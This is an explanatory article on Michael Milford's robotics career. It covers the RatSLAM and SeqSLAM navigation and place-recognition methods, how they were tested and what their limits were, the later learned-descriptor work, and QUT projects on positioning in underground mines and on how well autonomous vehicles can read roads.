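# Michael Milford: from the RatSLAM doctorate to leadership of robotics at QUT

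## Doctorate at the University of Queensland and the RatSLAM system

Michael Milford is an Australian roboticist, a professor at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane and the director of its Centre for Robotics. His QUT staff profile, *Professor Michael Milford*, places his research at the intersection of robotics, neuroscience and computer vision. Much of it concerns how a machine can work out where it is.

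Roboticists call the hard version of that question simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. Bailey and Durrant-Whyte (2006), in *Simultaneous Localization and Mapping (SLAM)*, define it as building a map of a robot's surroundings while using that unfinished map to work out where the robot is. Each task depends on the other. Robots usually start with odometry, which estimates movement from wheel rotations or camera images, but its small errors add up. A robot whose heading is wrong by one degree will be about 1.75 metres off course after 100 metres. Better engineering can delay this build-up of error but not prevent it, because, as Milford (2008) points out in *From Rats to Robots*, an overview of his doctoral research, a wheel cannot in theory even start a robot moving without some slip.

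In loop closure, the robot recognises that it has returned to a place already on its map and corrects the error it has built up since it was last there. A false match can badly distort the map, because a robot that mistakes one corridor for another will move its estimated position to the wrong part of the building.

### The research group and its first model

Milford earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical and space engineering (2002) and a PhD in electrical engineering (2006), both from the University of Queensland, according to an older QUT staff biography, *Professor Michael Milford*. He told the journalist Brent Balinski that he had not thought much about rats before the PhD.

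The project began before Milford joined it. According to *Meet the engineer using rats to teach robots* (Balinski, 2019), Gordon Wyeth began looking at animal navigation around 1996, and Janet Wiles suggested that he consider the hippocampus, a brain region long associated with navigation. Wyeth and his doctoral student Brett Browning did the early work. Their results led to Australian Research Council funding for two more PhD scholarships. David Prasser worked on the vision system, and Milford, supervised by Wyeth, worked on the software.

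RatSLAM was modelled on rats because neuroscientists had spent more than thirty years recording from rats' neurons. They had found place cells, which fire when the animal is at one location, and head direction cells, which fire when its head faces one way. Milford's overview also considers bees and desert ants. The ants navigate very well, wandering far over the sand and then heading home in a nearly straight line, but most of what biologists knew about insects came from watching them.

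The group's first robot model copied that division, with one network for location and another for heading. Each was a continuous attractor network, in which every unit excites its neighbours and inhibits units further off, so that activity settles into a stable bump whose position gives the estimated location or heading. The model worked for short runs on a Pioneer robot in an arena two metres square, with coloured cylinders just outside the edge. Within an hour, however, the estimated position had drifted out of the arena. The robot steered by that estimate, so the researchers had to stop the tests before it hit something.

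Milford traces the failure to the split between the location and heading networks. Suppose the camera detects a pair of cylinders that the robot has seen before from two places, once while heading west and once while heading north. Two bumps appear in each network, but nothing records which heading belongs to which location. When the robot moves forward, each location bump could move west or north, but only one direction is correct for each. Averaging the headings would wrongly move both bumps north-west. Neuroscientists would recognise this as a form of the binding problem. Conventional probabilistic SLAM avoids it because each guess is a complete pose, which pairs a location with its own heading.

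### Pose cells

Milford, Wyeth and Prasser (2004) addressed this problem in *RatSLAM*, presented at a robotics conference in New Orleans, by using pose cells, a type of unit not copied from a rat. Each pose cell represents both a position and a heading. The cells form a three-dimensional block, with two axes for position and one for heading. One cell covers roughly 25 by 25 centimetres of floor and nine degrees of heading, and the 2004 version had about 180,000 cells. Two bumps of activity in different layers of the block represent different headings, so two guesses about the robot's pose can move independently.

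The program ran the same cycle five times a second, starting with the camera image. In 2004 the vision software recognised only coloured cylinders, reporting the colour, distance and bearing of each. About 700 "local view" cells, separate from the pose cells, encoded these combinations. Whenever a local view cell and a pose cell were active together, the link between them grew stronger. When the robot saw the same view again, activity passed along these links to the cells for the poses from which it had seen that view before. The researchers capped this activity, because the robot could not recover from being picked up and moved if the cap was too low, and could not cope with a view that fitted more than one place if it was too high.

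The program then uses odometry to shift the activity. Driving forward moves it within each layer, in the direction that layer represents, and turning moves it from layer to layer. Because a robot seldom moves by a whole number of cells, the program spreads the remainder over a cube of eight cells.

The network then settled in three steps. Active cells first excited their neighbours, within a layer and then across nearby layers. Each cell then lost 0.4 per cent of the gap between its activity and that of the strongest cell. Finally, the program rescaled all activity so that the total came to one. The inhibition in the second step was deliberately weak, to give the robot time to reach another landmark. On its own, it would have taken about 35 seconds to extinguish a bump of activity half as high as its rival.

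A later simulation in *Solving Navigational Uncertainty Using Grid Cells on Robots* (Milford, Wiles and Wyeth, 2010) illustrates this competition. The robot learned a virtual square ring of four corridors, four metres to a side, with two black and two white cues on the walls, so that every view matched another elsewhere. The researchers then removed the robot and placed it at a corner, facing west along the bottom corridor with a black cue in sight. Two bumps of about equal strength appeared because the robot could have been heading west in the bottom corridor or north in the left-hand one. As the robot moved west, odometry shifted one bump west and the other north, each according to its own heading.

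After about twelve seconds, the robot rounded the next corner and a second black cue came into view. If the northward guess had been right, the cue would have been white. The new view therefore strengthened the first bump but not the second, which had disappeared by sixteen seconds. A weaker third guess remained at another location where a black cue was also possible.

The same study tested whether this helped the robot to act. At each cue it had to turn towards either the inner or the outer wall, and the right choice depended on the place, not the colour. Over 40 trials it chose correctly 53 per cent of the time at the first cue, close to chance, and 93, 98 and 90 per cent of the time at the next three. When the layout of cues gave no way to tell the corridors apart, it stayed near chance throughout, so the improvement came from accumulating views.

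The 2004 tests were cruder but used a real robot, in a carpeted corridor area of about 20 by 10 metres in a campus building. Four coloured cylinders served as landmarks, and each run lasted 40 minutes. People walked through during the day, some wearing bright trousers that the vision software could mistake for a cylinder. The estimated path drifted further and further with odometry alone but stayed bounded with RatSLAM, and the estimated positions of each cylinder fell in tight clusters.

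Milford and colleagues then replaced the magenta cylinder with a second red one, so that two landmarks looked identical, and the path still stayed bounded. Twice the robot clipped an obstacle and its wheels slipped, causing a large error in its estimate, which later views corrected. It also learned a patch of sunlight as a blue cylinder and used it as a landmark. These experiments tested consistency rather than accuracy in metres. Their only baseline was the robot's raw odometry, so they could not show whether RatSLAM was better than the probabilistic methods of the day.

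### From pose cells to a usable map

In a later, longer test, the system closed the loop on successive laps of a 70-metre corridor circuit at the Queensland Centre for Advanced Technologies, but planning a route was harder.

The block of pose cells wraps round at its edges, so a bump of activity that leaves one face re-enters at the opposite one. This lets a limited number of cells cover a large building, but one cell may then represent several places. In one experiment the block nominally covered 10 by 5 metres, while the floor measured 28 by 13. Milford reports that the robot repeatedly tried to drive through a wall because the route planner treated neighbouring cells as neighbouring places.

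In response, the group added a second layer, the experience map, which is the subject of *Extending RatSLAM*, a chapter in Milford's book (Milford, 2008). The map is a graph in which each node, or "experience", records a pattern of pose cell activity and the view at that moment. Each link records the distance, direction and travel time to the next node. The program adds a node only when no existing one fits.

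When a robot closes a loop, the new link may put two nodes one metre apart when accumulated drift has left them six metres apart on the map. The program repeatedly moves every node a little towards the positions that its links imply, until the five-metre discrepancy is spread around the whole loop. To plan a journey, it adds up the travel times along the links and chooses the quickest route. On the floor where the earlier planner had failed, the robot reached all six of its test goals, though it strayed a long way from the planned route on two of them.

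By the end of the project, the robot could explore an unknown floor, map it, find its way around and adapt to simple changes. Springer published all of this work in 2008 as a book, *Robot Navigation from Nature*.

### A suburb and two office buildings

After his doctorate, Milford had a brief robotics postdoc at the University of Queensland, then spent three years as a research fellow on Thinking Systems, an initiative of the Australian Research Council and the National Health and Medical Research Council. The university's Queensland Brain Institute hosted the fellowship, which he finished at QUT after moving there in 2010. RatSLAM's two best-known demonstrations date from these years.

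In *Mapping a Suburb With a Single Camera*, Milford and Wyeth (2008) dropped the wheel encoders and the cylinders, and used one camera for both odometry and scene recognition. Loop closure depended on a run of familiar scenes rather than a single match, an idea Milford used again in SeqSLAM during his years at QUT. The camera, built into a MacBook laptop, recorded ten images a second at 640 by 480 pixels over a 66-kilometre car trip through the Brisbane suburb of St Lucia. According to Balinski, this was by far the largest area anyone had mapped with camera-based SLAM.

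Milford told Balinski that it "caused waves" but also won the group a lot of support. Wyeth recalled a conference where people who did not know him well began discussing the work in front of him and doubted that it was real: "there must be some trick!" His story contains no specific objection, but it suggests how unlikely a suburb-sized map from a laptop camera seemed in 2008.

The second demonstration tested whether RatSLAM could keep a map usable while people moved the furniture, a different problem from driving round a suburb once. Wyeth and Milford (2009) first reported it in *Towards Lifelong Navigation and Mapping in an Office Environment*, and a fuller journal account, "Persistent navigation and mapping using a biologically inspired SLAM system", followed in 2010. A Pioneer robot with a panoramic camera spent 11 days making mock deliveries in two working buildings at the University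 of Queensland. It was active for 37 hours in all, spread over every part of the day and night.

In the first building, which measured 43 by 13 metres, the robot explored for 117 minutes before an experimenter clicked six delivery points on the map it had made. Over eight days it attempted 1,017 deliveries and failed once. The experimenters then carried it to a second building, measuring 60 by 35 metres, and switched it on without any signal that it had been moved. It explored for 68 minutes and made 54 deliveries to five new points. Back in the first building, again without any signal, it resumed using its original map and made 72 more deliveries. It also drove itself to its charger whenever the battery ran low. Including those trips, it succeeded in 1,177 of 1,178 navigation trials.

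The one failure, delivery 579, happened in the robotics laboratory, a large open room where the robot could cross the floor along almost any line and so often saw views in unfamiliar sequences. The robot lost its position, got stuck in a corner and ran out of time. Delivery accuracy was also worst there.

For a robot meant to run for years, the size of the map matters as much as the success rate. A system that stores a new experience every time a door opens or a trolley moves will eventually store more than it can handle. Wyeth and Milford therefore laid a grid over the map and deleted experiences until each square held only one. The number of experiences levelled off at about 2,500 after the second building, and delivery times did not lengthen over the 11 days.

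The record is impressive, but the robot had some help. A person supervised it whenever it was running, it carried a laser scanner as well as a camera, and it had to cope with moved furniture but not moved walls. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, *RatSLAM and Grid Cells*, quote two weaknesses that the group acknowledged. The system dealt inefficiently with recurring changes, such as day and night, and its builders did not expect it to handle major changes to a building's layout. Another group, Müller, Weber and Wermter, later adapted the method to a humanoid robot in *RatSLAM on Humanoids* (2014).

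### How biological is RatSLAM?

Despite its name, RatSLAM was not a copy of a rat's brain, and Milford and his colleagues said so openly in their early papers. In 2004 they wrote that the orderly arrangement of its pose cells had no biological justification, but made the cells' activity easier to display and their connections easier to set. Milford told Balinski that the reason for inventing the cells was also practical, since they let the system handle uncertainty a little better.

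In 2005 Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group reported grid cells, neurons in the rat brain that fire at regularly spaced locations. Pose cells behave similarly, because the block wraps round and the bump passes through the same cell each time the robot has covered a fixed distance. Some grid cells, called conjunctive cells, also respond to the direction the animal is facing, which makes them even more like pose cells. According to the 2010 paper, RatSLAM dates from 2003, when there was little evidence of grid cells of any kind. Later writers tend to overlook this order of events. A 2025 review, *Deep Learning-Emerged Grid Cells-Based Bio-Inspired Navigation in Robotics*, describes RatSLAM as using grid cells to represent the robot's position.

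Milford and colleagues repeated the Mosers' experiments with a simulated robot, letting it roam a circular arena 3.2 metres across for four hours. The model's cells fired in a pattern of equilateral triangles, as a rat's grid cells do, with the firing spots about half a metre apart. When the researchers moved the arena's single visual cue 90 degrees round the wall, the whole pattern turned with it, as it does in rats. The triangles are weaker evidence of a likeness to grid cells because the researchers had laid out each layer of the model's cells as a hexagon in this version, and the rectangular layers of the office robot give rectangular patterns. They suggested that the hexagonal shape might be a matter of efficiency, with no effect on how well the robot navigates.

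The model's grid pattern was less stable in darkness than a rat's. The Mosers' group had found that a rat's pattern lasts through 30 minutes without light. In the simulation it decayed steadily, and within 24 minutes its correlation with the original had fallen to 0.1. The paper offered two explanations. Rats may use smell, touch or other cues that the robot lacked, or they may be better at keeping track of their own movement. The model also differs in design, since every pose cell is sensitive to heading, while only some grid cells are. This version of RatSLAM had a single grid spacing, whereas other theories combine several.

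The paper's main argument starts from the failure of the first robot model and does not need a close anatomical match. If a rat had only separate place and head direction cells, it would face the same binding problem whenever two places looked alike, yet wild rats find their way through large and confusing surroundings. Conjunctive grid cells would solve this problem as pose cells do. The paper therefore proposes that part of these cells' function may be to hold several guesses open until better evidence arrives.

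This hypothesis about rats comes from work on a robot, which shows that cells of this kind could do the job but not that they do it in rats. Milford and his co-authors thought that existing recordings could not test the hypothesis, because neuroscientists sampled a few dozen cells and averaged their firing over many minutes, so a second estimate of position lasting ten seconds would disappear in the average. They proposed testing real animals in the ring of look-alike corridors, but noted that a rat could earn its reward without knowing which corridor it was in, by learning to turn inward after two cues of the same colour and outward after two different ones. They therefore suggested changing the order of the correct turns so that only an animal that had worked out its exact position could get them all right.

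## Move to QUT and the SeqSLAM method

When Milford moved to QUT in 2010, RatSLAM could cope with moved furniture but handled the change from day to night inefficiently. Much of his work over the next decade addressed this weakness and led to SeqSLAM, a method for recognising a route in the dark, in heavy rain or in another season.

### Appointments and fellowships

QUT appointed Milford a lecturer in 2011, after his Thinking Systems fellowship. According to the older QUT biography, he received an early-career fellowship from the Australian Research Council in 2012, the scheme's first year. The fellowship gave him three years of salary and research support. The project's title, "Visual Navigation for Sunny Summer Days and Stormy Winter Nights", shares a phrase with the subtitle of the SeqSLAM paper.

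In 2013 Milford received a Microsoft Research Faculty Fellowship worth $110,000, according to his current QUT profile. He has also lived and worked in Boston, and his collaborators include Harvard and Boston universities. A paper he wrote with Boston University neuroscientist Michael Hasselmo and others won the best paper award at the 2013 Australasian Conference on Robotics and Automation.

The Australian Research Council's Centre of Excellence for Robotic Vision, funded by a competitive grant from the council, began in 2014 with its headquarters at QUT and Milford as a chief investigator. It combined robotics with computer vision so that robots could use cameras to understand their surroundings. Milford worked mainly on place recognition there, and several of the later studies of SeqSLAM came from the centre. He was still a chief investigator in September 2020, according to his staff profile,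 *Michael Milford*, published by the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision.

In 2014 he also won a Future Fellowship from the council, for a project that started in 2015. He planned to combine a computer model of human vision with a model of a rat's spatial memory, because rats remember places well but see poorly. He called it "a very Frankenstein type of project" in a QUT press release, *Robot researcher combines nature to nurture 'superhuman' navigation* (2014). He hoped it would help researchers study Alzheimer's disease, which damages the brain's sense of place early on.

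QUT had made him a senior lecturer by about this time. He was an associate professor by 2017, when he appeared in the World Science Festival's speaker profile *Michael Milford*, and a full professor by 2019.

### Why one image is not enough

Visual place recognition means deciding from camera images whether a robot has seen a place before and, if so, which place it is. Loop closure often depends on it, and it could also help a vehicle in a tunnel, where satellite positioning does not work.

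*Visual Place Recognition* (Lowry, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2016), a survey that Milford co-wrote, attributes the difficulty to the many ways in which a place can change its appearance. Another problem is that two different places can look almost the same.

The best-known method when Milford began this work was FAB-MAP, by Mark Cummins and Paul Newman. It picks out small distinctive features in an image, such as the corner of a window, and sorts them into a vocabulary of "visual words". Two images that share many words probably show the same place. The method works well when the features stay the same, but at night most of them disappear, and headlights and wet roads add new ones.

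A single night image may therefore look more like a daytime image of the wrong street than one of the right street. But a car moves along a road, so a run of images should match a run of neighbouring places in the same order. One image can easily match a wrong place best by chance, but a whole series of images is much less likely to match wrong places in the right order.

RatSLAM had already used sequences of familiar scenes to map St Lucia, and had shown that very small images could be enough for mapping. Milford (2019) recalled in his lecture slides, *Bio-inspiration for Deployed Autonomous Systems*, that SeqSLAM grew out of attempts to make simulated neurons reproduce sequences of images. He described the finished method, which has no simulated neurons, as an algorithmic simplification of those experiments.

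### How SeqSLAM works

Milford and Wyeth introduced the method in *SeqSLAM* (2012). It needs two drives along the same route. The program tries to match images from the second drive to stored images from the first.

The program first turns every image grey and shrinks it to a thumbnail. It then divides the thumbnail into small square patches and rescales the brightness within each one. This step, called patch normalisation, brings out detail in dark areas and reduces the effect of overall lighting.

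Next, the program compares each new image q with each stored image r, pixel by pixel:

D(r, q) = (1/N) × Σ |a(i) − b(i)|

Here a(i) and b(i) are the brightness of pixel i in the two thumbnails, and N is the number of pixels. Identical thumbnails have a difference of zero. The differences for all pairs of images form a grid called the difference matrix.

The third step enhances the contrast of this matrix locally. Talbot, Garg and Milford (2018), in *OpenSeqSLAM2.0*, a paper that presents a free software version of the method, give the formula in this form:

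D̂(r, q) = (D(r, q) − m) / s

The values m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the differences between image q and the stored images close to r. Suppose a night image differs by 50, 44 and 50 from three neighbouring images of a street, and by 30, 31 and 32 from three images of a dark underpass. The underpass images have lower raw differences, perhaps only because they are dark. After the third step, the 44 becomes about −1.4 and the 30 becomes about −1.2, so the middle image of the street becomes the best match. The program therefore favours an image that matches better than its neighbours, even if all the images from some distant part of the route have lower raw differences.

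Finally, the program searches for a straight path through the enhanced matrix. For a sequence of L images, it computes

S(r, q, v) = Σ D̂(r + vt, q + t), for t = 0, 1, …, L − 1

where v is the speed of the second drive, measured in stored places per new image. The program tries a range of speeds from each starting place and keeps the path with the lowest sum.

In a small example of this effect, a car records three frames while passing some of five stored places, and the program computes these differences. The example leaves out the contrast step to keep the numbers whole.

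| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Frame 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Frame 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Matching each frame on its own gives places 1, 3 and 5. If the car passes one place per frame, a path starting at place 1 has the sum 3 + 6 + 7 = 16, one starting at place 2 has 4 + 3 + 4 = 11, and one starting at place 3 has 6 + 5 + 3 = 14. The path through places 2, 3 and 4 has the lowest sum, although places 2 and 4 were not the best matches for their own frames.

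Without the speed limit, the program would choose the wrong answer. Places 1, 3 and 5 also lie on a straight path, and their sum is only 9, but the car would have had to travel twice as fast.

In the original method, the program accepts the winning path as a match only if it beats the best path outside its immediate neighbourhood by a set margin. A wide margin prevents false matches but also rejects some correct ones.

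### The 2012 results

Milford and Wyeth tested SeqSLAM on video from two pairs of car journeys. One pair was at the Nürburgring, a German racing circuit, in different weather and seasons. The other was in Alderley, a suburb of Brisbane, on a sunny day and on a night of heavy rain.

*Place Recognition with ConvNet Landmarks*, a conference poster by Sünderhauf, Shirazi and colleagues (2015), reprinted the page of the 2012 paper that lists its settings. The thumbnails measured 64 by 32 pixels for Alderley and 32 by 24 for the Nürburgring. Each path covered 320 frames, and the program tried 23 speeds, from 0.6 to 1.48 times the average. According to Milford and Wyeth, virtually no features in the Alderley images were recognisable both by day and by night. A person comparing single frames would have had to rely on the meaning of objects, such as a yellow street sign.

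On videos where FAB-MAP failed, SeqSLAM reached a recall of up to 60 per cent at 100 per cent precision. This means that, at its best, it found 60 per cent of the possible matches and reported no false ones. That balance is useful for a robot, because it can wait for the next match but a false one may ruin its map.

Milford and Wyeth acknowledged that the comparison was not entirely fair to FAB-MAP, which was not designed for video of such low effective resolution. *Visual Route Recognition with a Handful of Bits* (Milford, 2012), a companion paper, partly answers this objection by comparing sequence matching with FAB-MAP 2.0 on a standard 70-kilometre dataset. Milford's method did as well or better with images as small as four pixels, and also when he reduced the brightness of each pixel to two bits, or four shades of grey.

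A four-pixel image usually cannot identify a place on its own. *Long Exposure Localization in Darkness Using Consumer Cameras* (2025) contains a test that helps to explain why a sequence of such images can. Without patch normalisation and local contrast enhancement, the correct image ranked barely better than chance. With both steps, it almost never came first but always ranked very high. A system that matched single images would still have been wrong nearly every time, but a sequence search could find the run of high-ranking images.

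The SeqSLAM paper won the award for best robot vision paper at the 2012 International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in Saint Paul, Minnesota. On his QUT page, Milford lists it among his key publications and calls it a breakthrough for navigation in difficult conditions.

### Viewpoint, speed and search cost

A year later, Sünderhauf, Neubert and Protzel (2013) of Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany tested SeqSLAM independently. For *Are We There Yet?*, they wrote their own version of the method and ran it on footage from a 728-kilometre railway in Norway. A broadcaster had filmed the ten-hour journey from the driver's cab once in each season. The footage, which roboticists call the Nordland dataset, later became a standard test.

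With ten-second sequences, the method found many correct matches at high precision, even between seasons. Sequences of twenty or thirty seconds worked better, but those under ten did much worse. Removing the local contrast step also reduced performance, and removing patch normalisation reduced it more.

The train always ran on the same rails with the camera in the same spot, so the researchers simulated a change of viewpoint. They cropped the thumbnails to 48 by 32 pixels and moved the winter crop sideways by up to six pixels, an eighth of its width, which caused performance to collapse. This is the most serious weakness in the original method, because a car may return in another lane and a walking robot rarely repeats its exact path. SeqSLAM had still found matches at the Nürburgring, where the cars took somewhat different racing lines, so it could tolerate a little sideways movement.

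Sünderhauf and colleagues blamed the pixel-by-pixel comparison, not the search for sequences. If they were right, a better way of comparing images could replace the thumbnails without changing the rest of the method. Most later work has taken this approach.

Better images do not solve the problem of varying speed, because a straight path through the matrix assumes that the ratio between the speeds of the two drives stays roughly constant. When Talbot and colleagues compared three ways of searching the matrix, the original straight-path search did best on Nordland, where the true path is straight, and worst on a road dataset from Eynsham, near Oxford, where the true path is jagged. The best method on Eynsham counted how many of the strongest matches fell inside a cone around each candidate. It came last on Nordland because the strongest raw matches between summer and winter were often in the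 wrong place.

The same study found that sequences of 10 to 20 frames gave most of the benefit on both datasets. It also found that a simple limit on the path's score was about as good for accepting or rejecting a match as the original comparison with the best rival, and worked over a range of settings four to six times as wide. That wider range is a good reason to prefer the simple limit when setting up a robot in a new place, with no known correct matches to tune it on.

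Hansen and Browning (2014), in *Visual place recognition using HMM sequence matching*, had already replaced the straight line with a path that could bend within limits on speed. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method common in speech recognition, where people also say the same word at different speeds. An efficient algorithm then found the most likely path. On seven outdoor datasets, their method had better precision and recall than SeqSLAM.

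The third limit is the amount of computation the search needs. With the 2012 settings, the program adds up 23 paths of 320 values for each possible starting place, or about 7,400 values. Doubling the length of the map doubles the work. Milford and Wyeth's test ran in real time on an ordinary desktop processor, but a robot that keeps adding to its map will eventually fall behind. *MRS-VPR* (2019) reduced the computation by searching a coarse version of the sequence first and examining only the promising areas in detail. It was faster and more accurate than the original.

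Longer sequences also have practical drawbacks. A robot that has just switched on must travel for a while before it has enough images to match. In a city with many turns, its route may overlap an earlier one for only a short stretch of road, which a long sequence will miss.

### Learned descriptors replace the thumbnails

From about 2014, researchers began to replace the thumbnails with descriptors, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. The poster by Sünderhauf and colleagues summarises early work at the Centre of Excellence for Robotic Vision with networks trained to recognise objects and types of scene. The middle layers coped best with changes of light and season, and the top layers with changes of viewpoint. Compressing the descriptors cut the data by 99.6 per cent and kept 95 per cent of the performance. The system could then search 100,000 places three times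 a second.

Milford also tried to fix SeqSLAM's viewpoint problem directly. In *Sequence Searching With Deep-Learnt Depth*, Milford, Shen and colleagues (2015) used a neural network to estimate depth and then generated artificial views from other positions. This raised recall at 100 per cent precision by a factor of 2.2 and allowed matches between different lanes of a road.

Chancán and Milford (2020), in *DeepSeqSLAM*, instead trained a network on the sequence itself. Their method matched summer to winter along the whole Nordland route with sequences of only two frames. The area under its precision-recall curve was 72 per cent, where 100 per cent is perfect, compared with 2 per cent for SeqSLAM, and the running time fell from about an hour to about a minute. The time saving is impressive, but SeqSLAM needs far more than two frames, so the gap in accuracy would probably be smaller with longer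 sequences.

By 2026, the best descriptors could recognise a place from one image, a task that had once required a sequence. In *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?*, Kim, Jung and Kim (2026) tested eleven descriptors on six datasets and counted how often the top match was correct. When they matched daytime images of Oxford to a map made at night, the scores ranged from 89.9 to 99.5 per cent. Matching summer images of Nordland to a winter map was harder, with scores from 22.7 to 96 per cent. These figures are not comparable with SeqSLAM's 60 per cent, because here the system always has to give an answer, and correct matches still count when others are wrong.

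Nordland scores also depend heavily on which matches count as correct. Kim and Jung's group accepted any match within ten frames of the true place, and a descriptor called MegaLoc scored 92.9 per cent. In *DisPlace*, Rajani, Milford and Fischer (2026) required the exact frame, and MegaLoc scored 69.8 per cent on the same pair of seasons.

Kim and colleagues found a further weakness when they mixed day and night images in one map, as a fleet of cars might do. The AnyLoc descriptor, which uses a general-purpose image model without extra training, had scored 95.9 per cent on the Oxford night map. When they added daytime images of other places, all at least 100 metres away, its score fell to 20.2 per cent because it was matching daytime images to other daytime images. Another descriptor, SALAD-CM, stayed at 99.3 per cent, so not all learned descriptors have this problem.

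Rajani and colleagues at QUT developed a method that compares descriptors from several journeys over the same route and finds the combinations of numbers that differ most between places but least between visits to the same place. It then stores one short descriptor per place. For summer images of Nordland, MegaLoc's score rose from 79.5 per cent with the best single season to 82.5 per cent with the other three seasons combined. The score of an older descriptor, NetVLAD, rose much more, from 44 to 65.3 per cent.

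### Where sequence matching is still useful

*Sequence Based Filtering for Visual Route Based Navigation* reports that sequence matching greatly improves simple descriptors that need little computation but only slightly improves accurate ones, and that it adds computing time. This suggests that a car with a powerful processor and a well-trained descriptor may have little need for it in a familiar kind of city, and that it would be more useful for a small robot or one in surroundings unlike the training images.

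*Beyond Appearance* (2026), from November, uses a SeqSLAM-style search in forests because large collections of forest images are scarce, and a network tested in a forest it was trained on might have memorised it. The search still degrades when speeds differ between runs or the robot travels the route in reverse.

*Ensemble-Based Event Camera Place Recognition Under Varying Illumination* (2025) adapts SeqSLAM to event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures. It also shortens the sequence near the start of a journey so that matching can begin before the robot has collected a full set of images.

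Some newer systems still use image sequences but drop the separate search. In SeqNet, which Sourav Garg and Milford published in 2021, a small neural network combines the descriptors of several consecutive images into one. *OptiCorNet* (2025) extends this approach and trains the whole process together.

Others keep the search and make it more flexible. *OpenNavMap* (2026) combines learned descriptors with dynamic programming, which can follow a bent or broken path where two journeys overlap only in parts. With 20-frame sequences, it gave more consistent matches than SeqSLAM. However, all the sequence methods compared still let through too many false matches, and the system needed a separate check that the geometry of the two images agreed.

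Even with better descriptors, a robot must still decide when to accept a match. The top candidate may be wrong, and a threshold that works in daylight may fail in conditions the robot has never encountered. *SAFEVPR* (2026) compares small patches of the two images and uses errors on known examples to set a threshold intended to limit the share of accepted matches that are false.

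## Leadership of robotics research at QUT

While research on place recognition continued at QUT, Milford led two projects that applied his group's methods outside the laboratory. The first, begun in 2017, aimed to locate vehicles in underground mines. The second tested how well AI could interpret roads in south-east Queensland.

### Positioning in underground mines

GPS does not work in underground mines. According to QUT (2017), wireless networks are also less reliable there because the rock interferes with their signals, so mine operators who wanted to track or automate their vehicles had to pay for extra infrastructure or laser scanners. A laser scanner measures the distance to the walls, but it cannot measure how far a vehicle has travelled along a long, uniform tunnel, because every stretch has the same shape.

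Milford's partners in the underground mining project were the machinery maker Caterpillar, the research organisation Mining3 and the Queensland Government, which contributed about A$428,000, according to Mining3's *Positioning enabling system*. According to QUT's *Automation-enabling positioning for underground mining*, the project aimed to develop a cheap camera system that could locate a vehicle to within a metre, and a multi-sensor system, accurate to centimetres, that would allow vehicles to drive themselves.

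The first tests in mines went badly, and the team had to add a filter that discarded images spoiled by blur, dust or the lights of oncoming vehicles. By 2018 the researchers had recorded data at several mines in Queensland and New South Wales, as Mining Monthly's *Australian research leading underground automation* reported. They used light vehicles and a load-haul-dump machine, which scoops up and carries ore. Balinski wrote that the trials used RatSLAM, SeqSLAM and other methods.

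*LookUP* (Zeng, Jacobson and colleagues, 2019) then described a more precise system with two cameras. The forward-facing camera gives only a rough location, the nearest point on the map, by matching whole images to stored ones. The second camera points at the ceiling, where dust and other vehicles' lights interfere less. The program fetches the ceiling image stored for the matched point and works out how far the view has shifted.

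Because a tunnel ceiling is mostly flat, four points visible in both images are in theory enough to calculate the shift. The program takes a small patch around each point and searches the other image for the patch with the smallest difference in pixel brightness, much as SeqSLAM compares thumbnails. Pipes, cables and rough rock cause misleading matches, so a neural network first picks the best points. To train it without labelling images by hand, the researchers ran the matching step on a dense grid of points and trained the network to prefer points whose shifts agreed with the others. If fewer than 60 per cent of the points agree, or the shift exceeds two metres, the program keeps the rough location.

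The team tested LookUP on recordings of about 50 kilometres of driving in two mines. Its average error was about 1.2 metres, but the researchers left out every frame in which the rough location was wrong by more than ten metres. They did so because the second stage could hardly correct such errors, but a driverless vehicle could not leave those frames out. LookUP processed about five frames a second on a desktop processor, excluding the time taken by the first stage.

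An earlier paper had reported an average error of 9.44 metres for the rough system, but that figure included the worst frames and relied on a less accurate reference. Comparing the two averages therefore makes LookUP's improvement look much larger than it was. At best, LookUP reduced the error on a test drive by about 27 per cent. Its accuracy came close to the one-metre goal for cameras, but not to the few centimetres that Milford had said would allow a vehicle to run autonomously.

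It is unclear whether any mine adopted the technology. In 2018 Milford described the commercial hand-off to Caterpillar as still to be done. QUT now lists the project as completed, and Adam Jacobson, one of its research engineers, went on to work for Caterpillar, according to QUT's *Adam Jacobson*. A speaker biography in the Australian Shareholders' Association's *Queensland Investor Summit 2026* credits Milford's team with patented commercial technology developed with companies such as Ford and Caterpillar, but names no mine that uses it.

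### The 2019 road study

The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads worked with QUT and iMOVE, a cooperative research centre for transport, on a study of autonomous vehicles that ran from August 2018 to January 2020, according to Austroads' *Future Vehicles Trials*. The department wanted to know how the vehicles would cope with its roads and whether the roads needed to change. Road signs and lane markings are made for human drivers. On a country road without a centre line, a person imagines one and crosses it freely to avoid an obstacle, which Milford said was very hard for an autonomous car. In early tests, his team's software mistook a paint spill for a lane marking, according to QUT (2019).

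The researchers fitted an electric Renault Zoe, which they called ZOE1, with cameras, a laser scanner on the roof and satellite positioning. A person drove it just over 1,200 kilometres over three months in 2019, by day and night and in wet and dry weather. The software never controlled the car. The team collected about 20 terabytes of data and used it to train and test open-source algorithms.

iMOVE's *Road Infrastructure Readiness Study* (2020) gives the results for signs as percentages of the number of signs actually present. False detections can therefore exceed 100 per cent.

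| Test | Correct detections | False or wrongly classified detections |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only, day | 40% | 120% |
| Camera only, night | 20% | 180% |
| Camera only, motorways | 20% | 165% |
| Camera only, rural roads | 35% | 175% |
| Camera only, arterial roads | 45% | 120% |
| Camera with annotated map | 96% | 4% |

The annotated map already contained the signs, so the system could check the camera's detections against it. Milford's team considered such maps the most important way to improve the cameras' performance. That conclusion is plausible, but the test with the map covered only 255 signs, compared with nearly 30,000 in the daytime test without it. The test with the map also could not show what happens when a map is out of date. Milford said that maps would probably need real-time updates on temporary obstructions and changes to signs.

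In the final report, quoted in iMOVE's *Autonomous vehicles and Australian roads*, the researchers blamed most failures on their own approach, above all on how little they had trained the algorithms, so the 40 per cent figure does not measure what commercial cars could do in 2019. In a separate Austroads study from the same year, a product from the driver-assistance company Mobileye found 99 per cent of the speed signs that human surveyors had identified on a smaller sample of roads.

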